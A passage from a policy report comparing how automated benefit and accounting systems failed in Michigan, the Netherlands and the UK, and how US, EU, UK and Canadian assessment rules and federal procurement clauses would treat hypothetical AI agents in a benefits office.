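Refunds did not compensate anyone for bankruptcy or for years without the money. Bauserman and others sued for damages, and the agency argued that the state's unemployment law already gave them a remedy. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the claimants. The majority held that people can recover damages from the state for breaches of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and would have denied damages under it.

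The state settled for $20 million that October. A court gave final approval in January 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency said about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who had paid or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves, as Michigan Public reported in *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Just over 3,000 people shared the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, published by their lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers.

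Claimants had less success against individual officials. The federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity. The court reasoned that the four people still in that suit had received notices and could have appealed before the state took anything from them, and that no earlier case clearly made such a procedure unlawful.

### The Netherlands: full repayment for small faults

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards registered childcare. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and officials checked those that scored highest. The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. This was the closest of the four systems to modern AI because the model learned from past cases, although it only selected which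 applications to check.

A repayment rule ruined families. If parents could not document part of their childcare costs, or had paid slightly too little of their own share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to all clients of childminding agencies they suspected of fraud, as at one agency in Eindhoven in 2014. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the full-repayment rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

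The warnings came from inside the authority as well as from parents and their lawyers. In March 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of the families, and journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. It blamed the tax authority, ministers and the administrative courts, as well as parliament itself, which had passed a law that made little allowance for hardship. The government resigned a month later.

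Because individual assessment of compensation claims went slowly from the start, the government promised in December 2020 to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever their loss. More than 69,000 people applied, and the compensation agency finished its main assessments only at the end of 2025, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 60 per cent of recognised parents received exactly the minimum, and the average was €40,400, according to figures the government gave to the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The total by then was over €1.7 billion. Dividing that by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised parents, so more than a third of applicants probably did not qualify.

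A flat minimum payment gives some people more than they lost. When senators asked how often this had happened, the government reported the sums it had paid but did not estimate the excess. It may be unable to find out without the case-by-case work that the flat payment was meant to avoid.

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim further damages, and many of those claims are still open. A progress report from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) describes repair work well beyond the original benefit, including parents' other debts, help from local councils, and separate schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives. The government aims to complete financial compensation by the end of 2027, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette.

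### Child Benefit: travel records as evidence of emigration

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, and HMRC relies on them to report a move abroad. In 2024 it piloted a new check in which the Home Office, the interior ministry, compared claimants' details with airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes what followed.

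HMRC knew that the data had gaps. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip could look like a real one. The data covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. During the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which employers file for tax purposes, for signs of continuing UK employment. This check removed 12 per cent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

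In August 2025 HMRC began a wider rollout without the first step, the PAYE check. The experienced staff were not yet available, and HMRC judged the check too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. It also sent an untested 14-page form with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). By accident, the Home Office data now covered absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some enquiries concerned children born after the supposed absence.

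Operations and policy staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May. Nobody in senior management had overall responsibility for the exercise. A cross-government board approved the wider use of the data that summer, but HMRC did not tell the board about the changes because it regarded them as internal matters outside the board's remit.

HMRC suspended a family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and only then asked for proof of residence. By the end of October it had done this to 23,794 claimants. It told the auditors that staff, not software, made each suspension. If so, a law that applied only to fully automated decisions would not have protected these families. Staff involvement did not protect them either, because the procedure staff followed left out the most useful evidence.

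Claimants reported the problem by telephone, and journalists and members of Parliament took up their cases. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes reports of hundreds of affected households in Northern Ireland, and then of others across Britain. Many people in Northern Ireland fly home through the Republic of Ireland and cross the land border, so UK flight data does not record their return. Formal complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so a manager who monitored only that figure would have missed the problem.

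Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October. HMRC kept opening new enquiries until the end of the month. The auditors' figures show that it opened 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October, the highest weekly total of the rollout. The slow start had given HMRC a chance to catch the fault before it opened most of the enquiries. It opened only about 2,000 in the first seven weeks, then some 22,000 in the next seven.

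HMRC corrected its errors quickly compared with the other cases. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler PAYE check, which led to 5,327 payments being automatically reinstated by mid-November. Other claimants could confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments. By the end of December it had closed 93 per cent of the eligible claimants' cases, but it could not tell the auditors how long an average family had gone without money.

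As the review went on, HMRC's count of restored payments rose from "more than 3,600" in November to 17,000 in January, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. HMRC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that by 27 July 2026 it had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open (Marks, 2026). The drop from 17,000 to 14,400 suggests that HMRC had restored some payments before reaching a final decision, or had changed how it counted. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people under enquiry were eligible.

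Some of these claimants may have been found eligible because of the easier test, in which HMRC accepted people's word by telephone. The exercise also found real overpayments. HMRC puts the gross savings at £60 million, against the £128 million it had expected for the year. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC presents the low figure as a sign of limited harm, but it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress.

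The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC has restored the PAYE check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, shortened the forms and excluded Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland. Most importantly, families get at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close were ineligible. HMRC wants to extend the period over which it looks for absences, this time checking that the absence did not come before the claim.

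### Horizon: convictions that Parliament quashed

The Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Errors in the software falsely showed money missing, as Scottish Legal News' *Three Horizon victims yet to be traced after convictions quashed* recounts. Under their contracts, the self-employed sub-postmasters who ran most branches had to cover any shortfall, and investigators treated the system's figures as proof of theft or false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, which sub-postmasters had no access to.

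Sub-postmasters complained about Horizon from its early years, and the magazine *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009. In 2013 forensic accountants hired by the Post Office reported software defects that had affected branch accounts. The Post Office had stopped its own Horizon prosecutions by 2015, but it kept defending the system until 2019, when the High Court ruled for 555 claimants and found that Horizon's errors could have caused the shortfalls in branch accounts.

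Courts then began to overturn convictions one appeal at a time. The compensation scheme for people cleared this way had 111 eligible claimants by October 2024, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 2 June 2025* (2025). To overturn convictions much faster, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. On 24 May 2024, the Act quashed every conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its criteria, without an appeal or a review of the evidence. Ministers accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money.

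Identifying the people whose convictions the Act had quashed took longer than quashing them. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025), which covers England and Wales, reports that officials started from 944 records of people who might have such convictions, 40 of which lacked enough information to trace a conviction. By December 2025 officials had assessed 1,002 people and found that the Act had cleared 611 of them, according to a summary of a minister's correspondence in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). They had notified 574 of these by late October, which left 37 people who had been innocent in law for 17 months without being officially told. Officials identified 29 people as qualifying only after their initial assessment. A separate Scottish Act had quashed 64 convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's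 *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*.

Compensation had reached about £1,475 million for more than 11,500 claimants by 27 February 2026 (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 27 February 2026*, 2026). Most claimants had no conviction. The largest share, £882 million, went through a scheme for sub-postmasters who had covered false shortfalls with their own money. People whose convictions the courts had overturned could take a fixed £600,000 instead of having their losses assessed.

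### How long detection, stopping and repair took

In the table, detection means the first time the body itself, its advisers or an official watchdog recorded the fault. The people affected usually knew earlier. The Dutch times are measured from the Eindhoven case in 2014, although the full-repayment rule was older.

| Case | From start to detection | From start to stop | From stop to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
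| Michigan, MiDAS | 22 months at most | 22 months | 2 years to the end of the review; more than 8 years to damages |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | About 3 years | About 5 years | About 8 years, if the government meets its 2027 target |
| UK, Child Benefit | About 2½ months | About 3 months | 2 months for most eligible families; about 100 cases open after 9 months |
| UK, Horizon | About 14 years | About 16 years | About 9 years to the quashing Act; compensation unfinished |
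| Australia, Robodebt | Before launch | Over 4 years | 8 months to first refunds; up to 8½ years to final payments |

HMRC's error was easier to catch and fix than the others. A family notices a missing payment within weeks, whereas a debt letter about old benefits may go to an address the person left years ago. HMRC also already held the employment records that settled many of the cases. Horizon's errors were hard to catch because each shortfall looked like one person's dishonesty, and only a comparison across branches could reveal a pattern.

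Officials did not always act promptly on problems they knew about. Robodebt's officials had legal advice before they started, and the Dutch authority had Palmen's advice more than two years before full repayment ended. Better monitoring would have given these officials information they already had. It might have helped more at HMRC, which counted compliant and non-compliant claims during the rollout but had no direct measures or targets for claimants' experience.

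These cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often public automation fails or whether it makes more mistakes than clerks do. A public body that catches a fault after fifty files rarely publishes anything about it, so the record mostly omits safeguards that worked. The errors in HMRC's pilot nearly went unpublished too. In 2024 HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people in the pilot and later confirmed that 1,411 of them (39 per cent) were eligible. It judged the pilot a success and used the results to justify suspending payments immediately in the rollout.

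## Assessing an agent before it is used

As HMRC's pilot showed, testing a system in advance helps only if someone has to look for harm in the results and answer for it. Public bodies usually do this through an impact assessment, a written analysis before deployment of whom a system may harm and what the public body will do about it. Each government requires one only for systems that meet a certain test, and the result depends heavily on how a public body or its supplier describes the agent.

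Three invented agents in one benefits office show how the tests work:

- The letter agent drafts a letter explaining a decision that a caseworker has already made. The caseworker reads the draft and sends it.
- The address agent reads messages from claimants and updates their addresses in the benefit records, without asking anyone.
- The payment agent compares people's earnings with their awards and cuts payments by itself. This is the agent that misread monthly income as weekly.

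### The US test: is the AI a "principal basis" for the decision?

In memorandum M-25-21, OMB applies its main safeguards only to high-impact AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect". The effect must be on civil rights or privacy, access to programmes such as housing and education, access to critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

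OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The entry on benefits covers applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time.

The weak point is the word "principal", which OMB did not define. Under a footnote, AI can be part of a process on the presumed list without being high-impact, so long as its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Suppose the payment agent only recommended cuts, and caseworkers approved 98 of every 100. A claimant would say that the agent was making the decisions. The agency could reply that its staff had relied on the pay records, which they also had. The approval rate would be good evidence of whether the agent's output was a principal basis, but OMB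 does not tell agencies to collect it.

As designed, the payment agent is plainly high-impact, because the agent itself cuts the payment. The letter agent probably is not, since the caseworker has already decided the case. Translation could change that, because OMB presumes that AI translation is high-impact when the response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision. The letter agent might therefore need an assessment for its Spanish letters but not for its English ones.

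The address agent is harder to classify. A wrong address can cause someone to lose their benefits, although changing an address is not itself a decision about benefits. Address changes are not on the presumed list, so an agency that judged the agent low-impact would not have to justify this to its chief AI officer.

### What US agencies must do before launch

An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices:

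1. Test the AI before deployment against realistic outcomes, and prepare plans to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor the AI's performance and any harmful effects.
4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
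7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

The testing requirement could have caught the error of 3 March. A test on a few hundred real payslips, some monthly and some weekly, would have shown incomes jumping by a factor of four. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must still test it, for instance by feeding it cases and examining the results.

The impact assessment must contain:

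- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now
- the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose
- the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned measures against the harmful ones
- a schedule for reassessment, including after significant modifications
- costs and expected savings
- the comments of an independent reviewer
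- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

An agency may have to reassess an AI system even if the software hasn't changed, because OMB counts a change in the conditions in which staff use the AI as a possible significant modification. HMRC's decision to drop the employment check was such a change. A US agency that did the same with a high-impact agent would probably have to reassess it.

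The independent reviewer can be a colleague, because OMB requires only someone within the agency who took no part in the development. The official who accepts the risk should sit at the "lowest appropriate level", and OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for what the AI achieves. That person may know the work best, but will often be the one who most wants the launch to go ahead. In the Robodebt case, officials put a savings target ahead of the legal advice they had received.

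An agency must have a plan to discontinue a high-impact AI that performs badly, and it must describe measures against the harms it expects. These requirements do not amount to a full plan for failure, because the agency does not have to work out how it would find and correct wrong records or repay people.

The chief AI officer can waive practices, including the impact assessment. The officer can justify a waiver on the grounds that following the practice would interfere with critical operations or increase the overall risk to safety or rights. The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year.

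The previous memorandum, M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024, already used the "principal basis" test. It had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety, which the 2025 memorandum merged. The 2025 memorandum also dropped requirements that agencies tell people when AI had led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits, let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, and assess the effect of rights-impacting AI on equity. Independent evaluation was a separate practice under M-24-10 and is now one line in the impact assessment.

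The loss of the notice duty matters most for agents. Claimants who do not know that software cut their payment have little reason to suspect that it made the same mistake with hundreds of other people.

### The EU's benefits category

The EU's test depends on what a system is for. Point 5(a) of Annex III to the AI Act covers AI that public authorities, or companies acting for them, intend to use for evaluating people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or for granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "essential" broadly, to include unemployment, sickness, family and housing benefits, but leave out tax remission. An agent that wrongly withdrew a poor family's tax relief would therefore fall outside the category, even if the family lost as much as it would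 from a benefit cut.

A high-risk AI system remains high-risk when a human reviewer is added. One of the Commission's examples is a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. It is high-risk even though the case handler decides. A US agency could argue that the same system was not a "principal basis" for the decision.

A system's purpose is whatever its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The buyer can also change the purpose. If a benefits office uses a general office assistant to decide claims, the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

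The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, makes this riskier for the office. The original provider must normally give the new provider documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A benefits office that ignored this restriction would have to assess an agent whose weaknesses the original provider need not disclose.

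### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Some systems within an Annex III category can still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3) exempts a system whose intended use meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders or detecting duplicates.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed text.
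- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

All four assume that such a system does not materially influence the outcome. A system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation, health, reliability or movements. The Dutch tax authority's model scored parents by risk only to choose which ones to check. It would still count as profiling and be high-risk, even if that task seems preparatory. The Commission also classes AI as high-risk if it flags benefit applications for a fraud investigator, because a flag can itself delay or suspend a payment.

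The Commission gives two examples close to the boundary between exempt and high-risk systems. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk because its answers influence the decision. The classification depends on how much the case handler relies on the AI's judgement, even if both chatbots have the same interface.

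The payment agent cannot use the exemption, because reducing benefits is what point 5(a) describes. The letter agent probably falls outside the category, as long as it only explains a finished decision. If it began suggesting legal grounds for a refusal before the caseworker had decided, it would resemble the second chatbot.

The address agent is exempt, or outside the high-risk category altogether, if it only copies what claimants write. An agent that inferred from other data that someone had moved abroad would be evaluating where that person lives and therefore whether they are eligible. HMRC's travel-data check did much the same thing without AI, and an AI version would be high-risk.

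### Can a supplier escape by calling its agent preparatory?

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and has good reason to decide that it does, because the exemption releases the provider from the technical requirements and the deployer from the impact assessment. An agent is also easy to describe as a set of modest parts. A provider could divide the payment agent into a module that reads payslips, one that compares the figures with the award and one that changes the record. It could then claim that the payslip reader performs a narrow procedural task, since the Act's recitals give converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of one.

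The European Commission anticipated this in its draft, which treats AI components that together influence an individual decision as a single system. A component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption when it is part of such a system. The draft applies this rule expressly to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. It also says that a system is not preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case. On this reading, dividing the payment agent does not change its risk classification.

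The reply is weaker if the supplier sells the payslip reader alone and a caseworker does the rest. Reading a monthly figure as weekly is a data conversion error, so the module that seems most harmless would have caused all the damage on 3 March. The Commission denies the exemption to a component that feeds outputs which materially influence the examination of a case, and an income figure surely does. Yet it exempts AI that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits, even though a summary that omits a diagnosis can decide the case just as a wrong income figure can.

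The Commission justifies the medical example by saying that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. In the same draft, it also says that a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring human involvement. These positions are compatible only if case handlers actually check the original reports, but busy offices buy summarising tools to spare them that work.

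Enforcement may deter providers from claiming the exemption without good grounds. A provider that relies on it must write down which condition applies and why the system does not profile people, and must register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that enforce the Act, can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Until such an authority intervened, a benefits office that builds its own agent would decide for itself whether that agent is exempt.

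The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation. They are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and the consultation ran until 23 July, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

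### Article 27 and the plan for failure

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before deploying them. The fundamental rights impact assessment must describe:

- (a) the process in which the deployer will use the system
- (b) how long and how often it will use it
- (c) the kinds of people and groups the use is likely to affect
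- (d) the specific risks of harm to them
- (e) how people will oversee the system
- (f) what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements

Point (f) comes closer to a legal duty to plan for an agent's failure than anything in the US, British or Canadian assessment rules. For the payment agent, a useful answer would name the person who can suspend it and explain how staff could list every record the agent had changed and how fast underpaid claimants would get their money. A poor answer, with only a manager's name and a complaints address, might also satisfy the wording. Complaints would not reveal the 300 people whose payments had not yet changed.

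Point (b) is useful for agents because it also shows how many people one mistake can affect in a day. An honest answer might state, for example, that the agent will process 1,200 files a day with nobody approving the changes. An agent can start faster than HMRC's rollout did.

The six points do not expressly require a list of the other systems the agent can reach, although a careful description under point (a) would include one. Kumar reports in *The FRIA is coming* that privacy, security and compliance teams can usually describe an AI model, its supplier and its intended use, but are much less certain what it can access once it is connected to the organisation's other systems. This is one writer's impression from conversations with such teams, but it is consistent with the Canadian guide's example of an agent that closed cases through a link nobody had thought to block.

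The deployer must send the completed assessment to the market surveillance authority but does not have to wait for approval under the Act. For point (d), the deployer can use information from the provider. Most of the technical standards that should spell out the provider's own duties are still missing; only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to an update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

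Before the 2026 amendment, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" the assessment that EU data protection law already requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The amendment allows the deployer to cross-refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves repetition, since both documents describe the same process and many of the same risks, but it also makes it easier to reuse an old document that was not written to assess the risk of unpaid benefits. The deployer must still address anything in the six points that the older assessment does not cover, most likely point (f).

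The amendment also requires the questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must produce for deployers to leave room for those cross-references where relevant. A draft is out for comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. How the template treats point (f) will matter a good deal, because a box headed "complaint arrangements" would get a different answer from a question about how the deployer would restore a changed record.

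### Legal duties and policy in the United Kingdom

The UK has no category of high-risk AI. Most of its requirements for assessing an agent before use come from two older legal duties, which also apply to fixed-rule programs.

Data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Uses that always need one include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and large-scale use of health data. The public body must describe what it will do with the data, consider whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and explain how it will address them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection regulator before starting. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes.

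The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The law does not prescribe what form this takes or what the body decides, but the body must consider these needs before it acts, and courts enforce the duty.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty in its trials of live facial recognition. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The court also found the force's data protection assessment deficient. A benefits office could expect a similar ruling if it bought an agent and took the supplier's word that it worked equally well for everyone.

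The payment agent would need a data protection assessment, since it evaluates people automatically and cuts their income. The letter agent would need one if its letters drew on health data at scale, as disability benefit letters do. Whether the address agent would need one depends on how likely a mistake is to cause serious harm, which is easy to underestimate. For example, if one partner in a joint claim moves out and the agent changes the address for both, it could send that person's new address to a partner they have fled.

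The equality duty applies to all three agents. For the letter agent, it might mean checking whether claimants with learning disabilities or limited English can use the drafts.

Everything more specific to AI is policy. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published by the Government Digital Service in February 2025, sets out ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* gives teams guidance on matters such as transparency, accountability and fairness. A department that ignores either document breaks no statute, but a claimant's lawyer might use them to show what a careful department would have done.

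Neither legal duty expressly requires a plan for undoing an agent's mistakes. The measures in a data protection assessment could include one, and a good assessment of the payment agent would. But a public body could comply by concentrating on preventing errors while giving little thought to how to undo them.

### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is Treasury Board policy, similar in rank to the OMB memorandum, and binds most federal departments. It covers systems that help make an administrative decision about a client or replace an official's judgement, including those that work by fixed rules. Robodebt would therefore have needed an assessment under the directive, but not under the US memorandum. The AI Act probably would not have covered Robodebt either, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

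Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some questions measure risk, including how reversible a decision's effects are and how long they last. Others measure what the department has done to reduce the risk. The score on the risk questions, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Main requirements |
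|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone, after expert review |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and continuing | A person must make the final decision; the department's top official must approve the system |
| IV | Above 75% | Very high; irreversible and permanent | A person must make the final decision; more extensive expert review; the Treasury Board must approve the system |

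Canada's system improves on the others by attaching fixed consequences to each level. A US agency has to provide human oversight "suitable" for the use, and what counts as suitable is open to argument. A Canadian department whose payment agent scored at Level III could not let the agent cut a payment on its own.

The scoring also gives departments near a level boundary an incentive to collect mitigation points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation gets a 15 per cent reduction in its risk score. A system that starts at 55 per cent, in Level III, then drops into Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions is sensible, but some of them are documents and consultations, which do not make a wrong payment cut any easier to reverse. The department also answers the questions itself, so a team that regards a missed payment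 as "reversible" because the money can be sent later will get a lower risk score than a team that considers that the person could be evicted in the meantime.

The directive requires continuity plans for systems at Level III and above in case they become unavailable. Such a plan would not have helped anyone correct the payment agent's errors, because the agent never stopped running.

### How the three agents fare

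| | Letter agent | Address agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | Probably not high-impact, except perhaps when translating | Unclear; the agency decides | High-impact; assessment required unless waived or a pilot |
| EU, AI Act | Probably outside the benefits category | Not high-risk if it only copies what claimants write | High-risk; Article 27 assessment |
| UK | Equality duty; data protection assessment if it uses health data at scale | Equality duty; data protection assessment if the risk is high | Equality duty and data protection assessment |
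| Canada | Probably outside the directive | Probably outside the directive | Scored assessment; a person must decide from Level III |

The four systems agree on the payment agent, the most obviously dangerous of the three. They are weakest on the address agent, which can do similar damage more slowly. Suppose it misreads a batch of messages and records the wrong flat number for 400 claimants. The office's annual review forms go to the neighbours, 60 people fail to reply, and an old fixed-rule program suspends their benefits. Something similar happened in Michigan, where questionnaires went to old addresses and the system treated a failure to reply as fraud.

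Under the US memorandum, the office might have assessed neither program, because the address agent made no decisions and the program that suspended the benefits was not AI. The EU's rule on combined systems may not help, since the Commission wrote it for several AI systems working together. Canada's directive would cover the program that suspends benefits, and a UK data protection assessment should cover how personal data moves through both. To catch this problem in advance, an office would have to ask what else relies on the records its agent can change, whether or not the agent itself needs an assessment.

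## Contract terms that public buyers impose on AI suppliers

When a public body buys an AI agent instead of building one, the supplier (the company that sells or runs the system) holds much of the evidence about an error. The public body can insist on seeing that evidence only if a contract or statute gives it the right. The supplier may have a reason to delay, because the logs could show that the supplier was at fault.

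The Horizon scandal shows how a poor contract can add to the cost of obtaining evidence. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, limited how many times a year the Post Office could request audit data without paying extra. Those records could show what had happened in a branch's accounts, yet the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters without always obtaining them.

### What a benefits office cannot find out alone

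Suppose that the payment agent of 3 March comes from a supplier, which built it on a language model from a separate AI developer. Each organisation then holds part of the explanation:

- The benefits office has its own database, which should show that the agent changed a claimant's income and when.
- The supplier has the agent's logs, which may show which payslip it read, how it interpreted the figure and which version of the model it was using.
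- The developer knows whether it altered the model shortly before the errors began.

With only its own database, the office could list every change the agent had made since 3 March but could not easily tell which 1,200 were wrong, so staff would have to reopen the payslips one by one. The supplier might also have heard of the fault earlier from another customer.

The office therefore needs a contract that gives it prompt notice of incidents, access to logs, warning of changes to the model and practical help with corrections. It also needs a way to take its data elsewhere and compensation for any damage.

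### The White House instructions to federal buyers

OMB set the general rules for US agencies in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which it issued on the same day as M-25-21. The memorandum covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from autumn 2025. Agencies must seek terms that:

- stop the supplier from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent
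- let the agency test and monitor the system during the contract
- support the minimum practices for high-impact AI
- give the agency notice before the supplier adds new AI features
- make it possible to move data and models to another supplier

OMB left most of the contract wording to the agencies, so one agency might get an agent's logs within a day while another has to negotiate for them, even though both follow the memorandum. The law firm Bradley (2026) expects similar requirements to enter the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing.

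M-26-04, the memorandum on "Unbiased AI Principles", addresses a separate concern, that language models give ideologically slanted answers. It is relevant here mainly because the executive order behind it makes suppliers pay to remove a model if an agency ends the contract over a breach of those principles. The most important set of federal AI contract terms later included the same liability term, so it treats bias more strictly than a wrong benefit payment.

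### The GSA clause, from draft to final text

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through, so its standard terms can apply to many agencies at once. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, went through two drafts in 2026.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government ownership of everything it put into an AI system and of all outputs, including logs and any "action produced by the AI System". A supplier had to report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it was resolved, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. The contractor, the company that signs with the government, was responsible for the conduct of every other company that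 provided or operated the AI.

For agents, the draft also required a way for humans to intervene and a summary of the steps between input and output. The summary had to cover the agent's decision points, its sources and its reasons for passing work to a particular model.

Suppliers disliked much of this, especially a ban on all foreign AI components and a rule barring the AI from refusing government requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies. The June draft dropped the rule on refusals and softened the ban. GSA retitled it *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems* and took comments on it until 3 August. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft left unchanged the incident deadline, the daily updates, the log period and the requirement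 for a traceable summary of an agent's steps.

The clause is now in force, although it is not yet a permanent regulation. GSA issued it at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, can decide whether to add it to existing ones (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An agency could therefore still be running an AI agent under an older contract with none of these terms.

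| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor supplies or uses | Language models that process government data, except in common office products or for incidental tasks | Language-model products that the government buys, including agents and AI-enabled office tools |
| Notice that the supplier has broken the clause | No separate duty | 72 hours, for any known breach | 72 hours, for a material breach |
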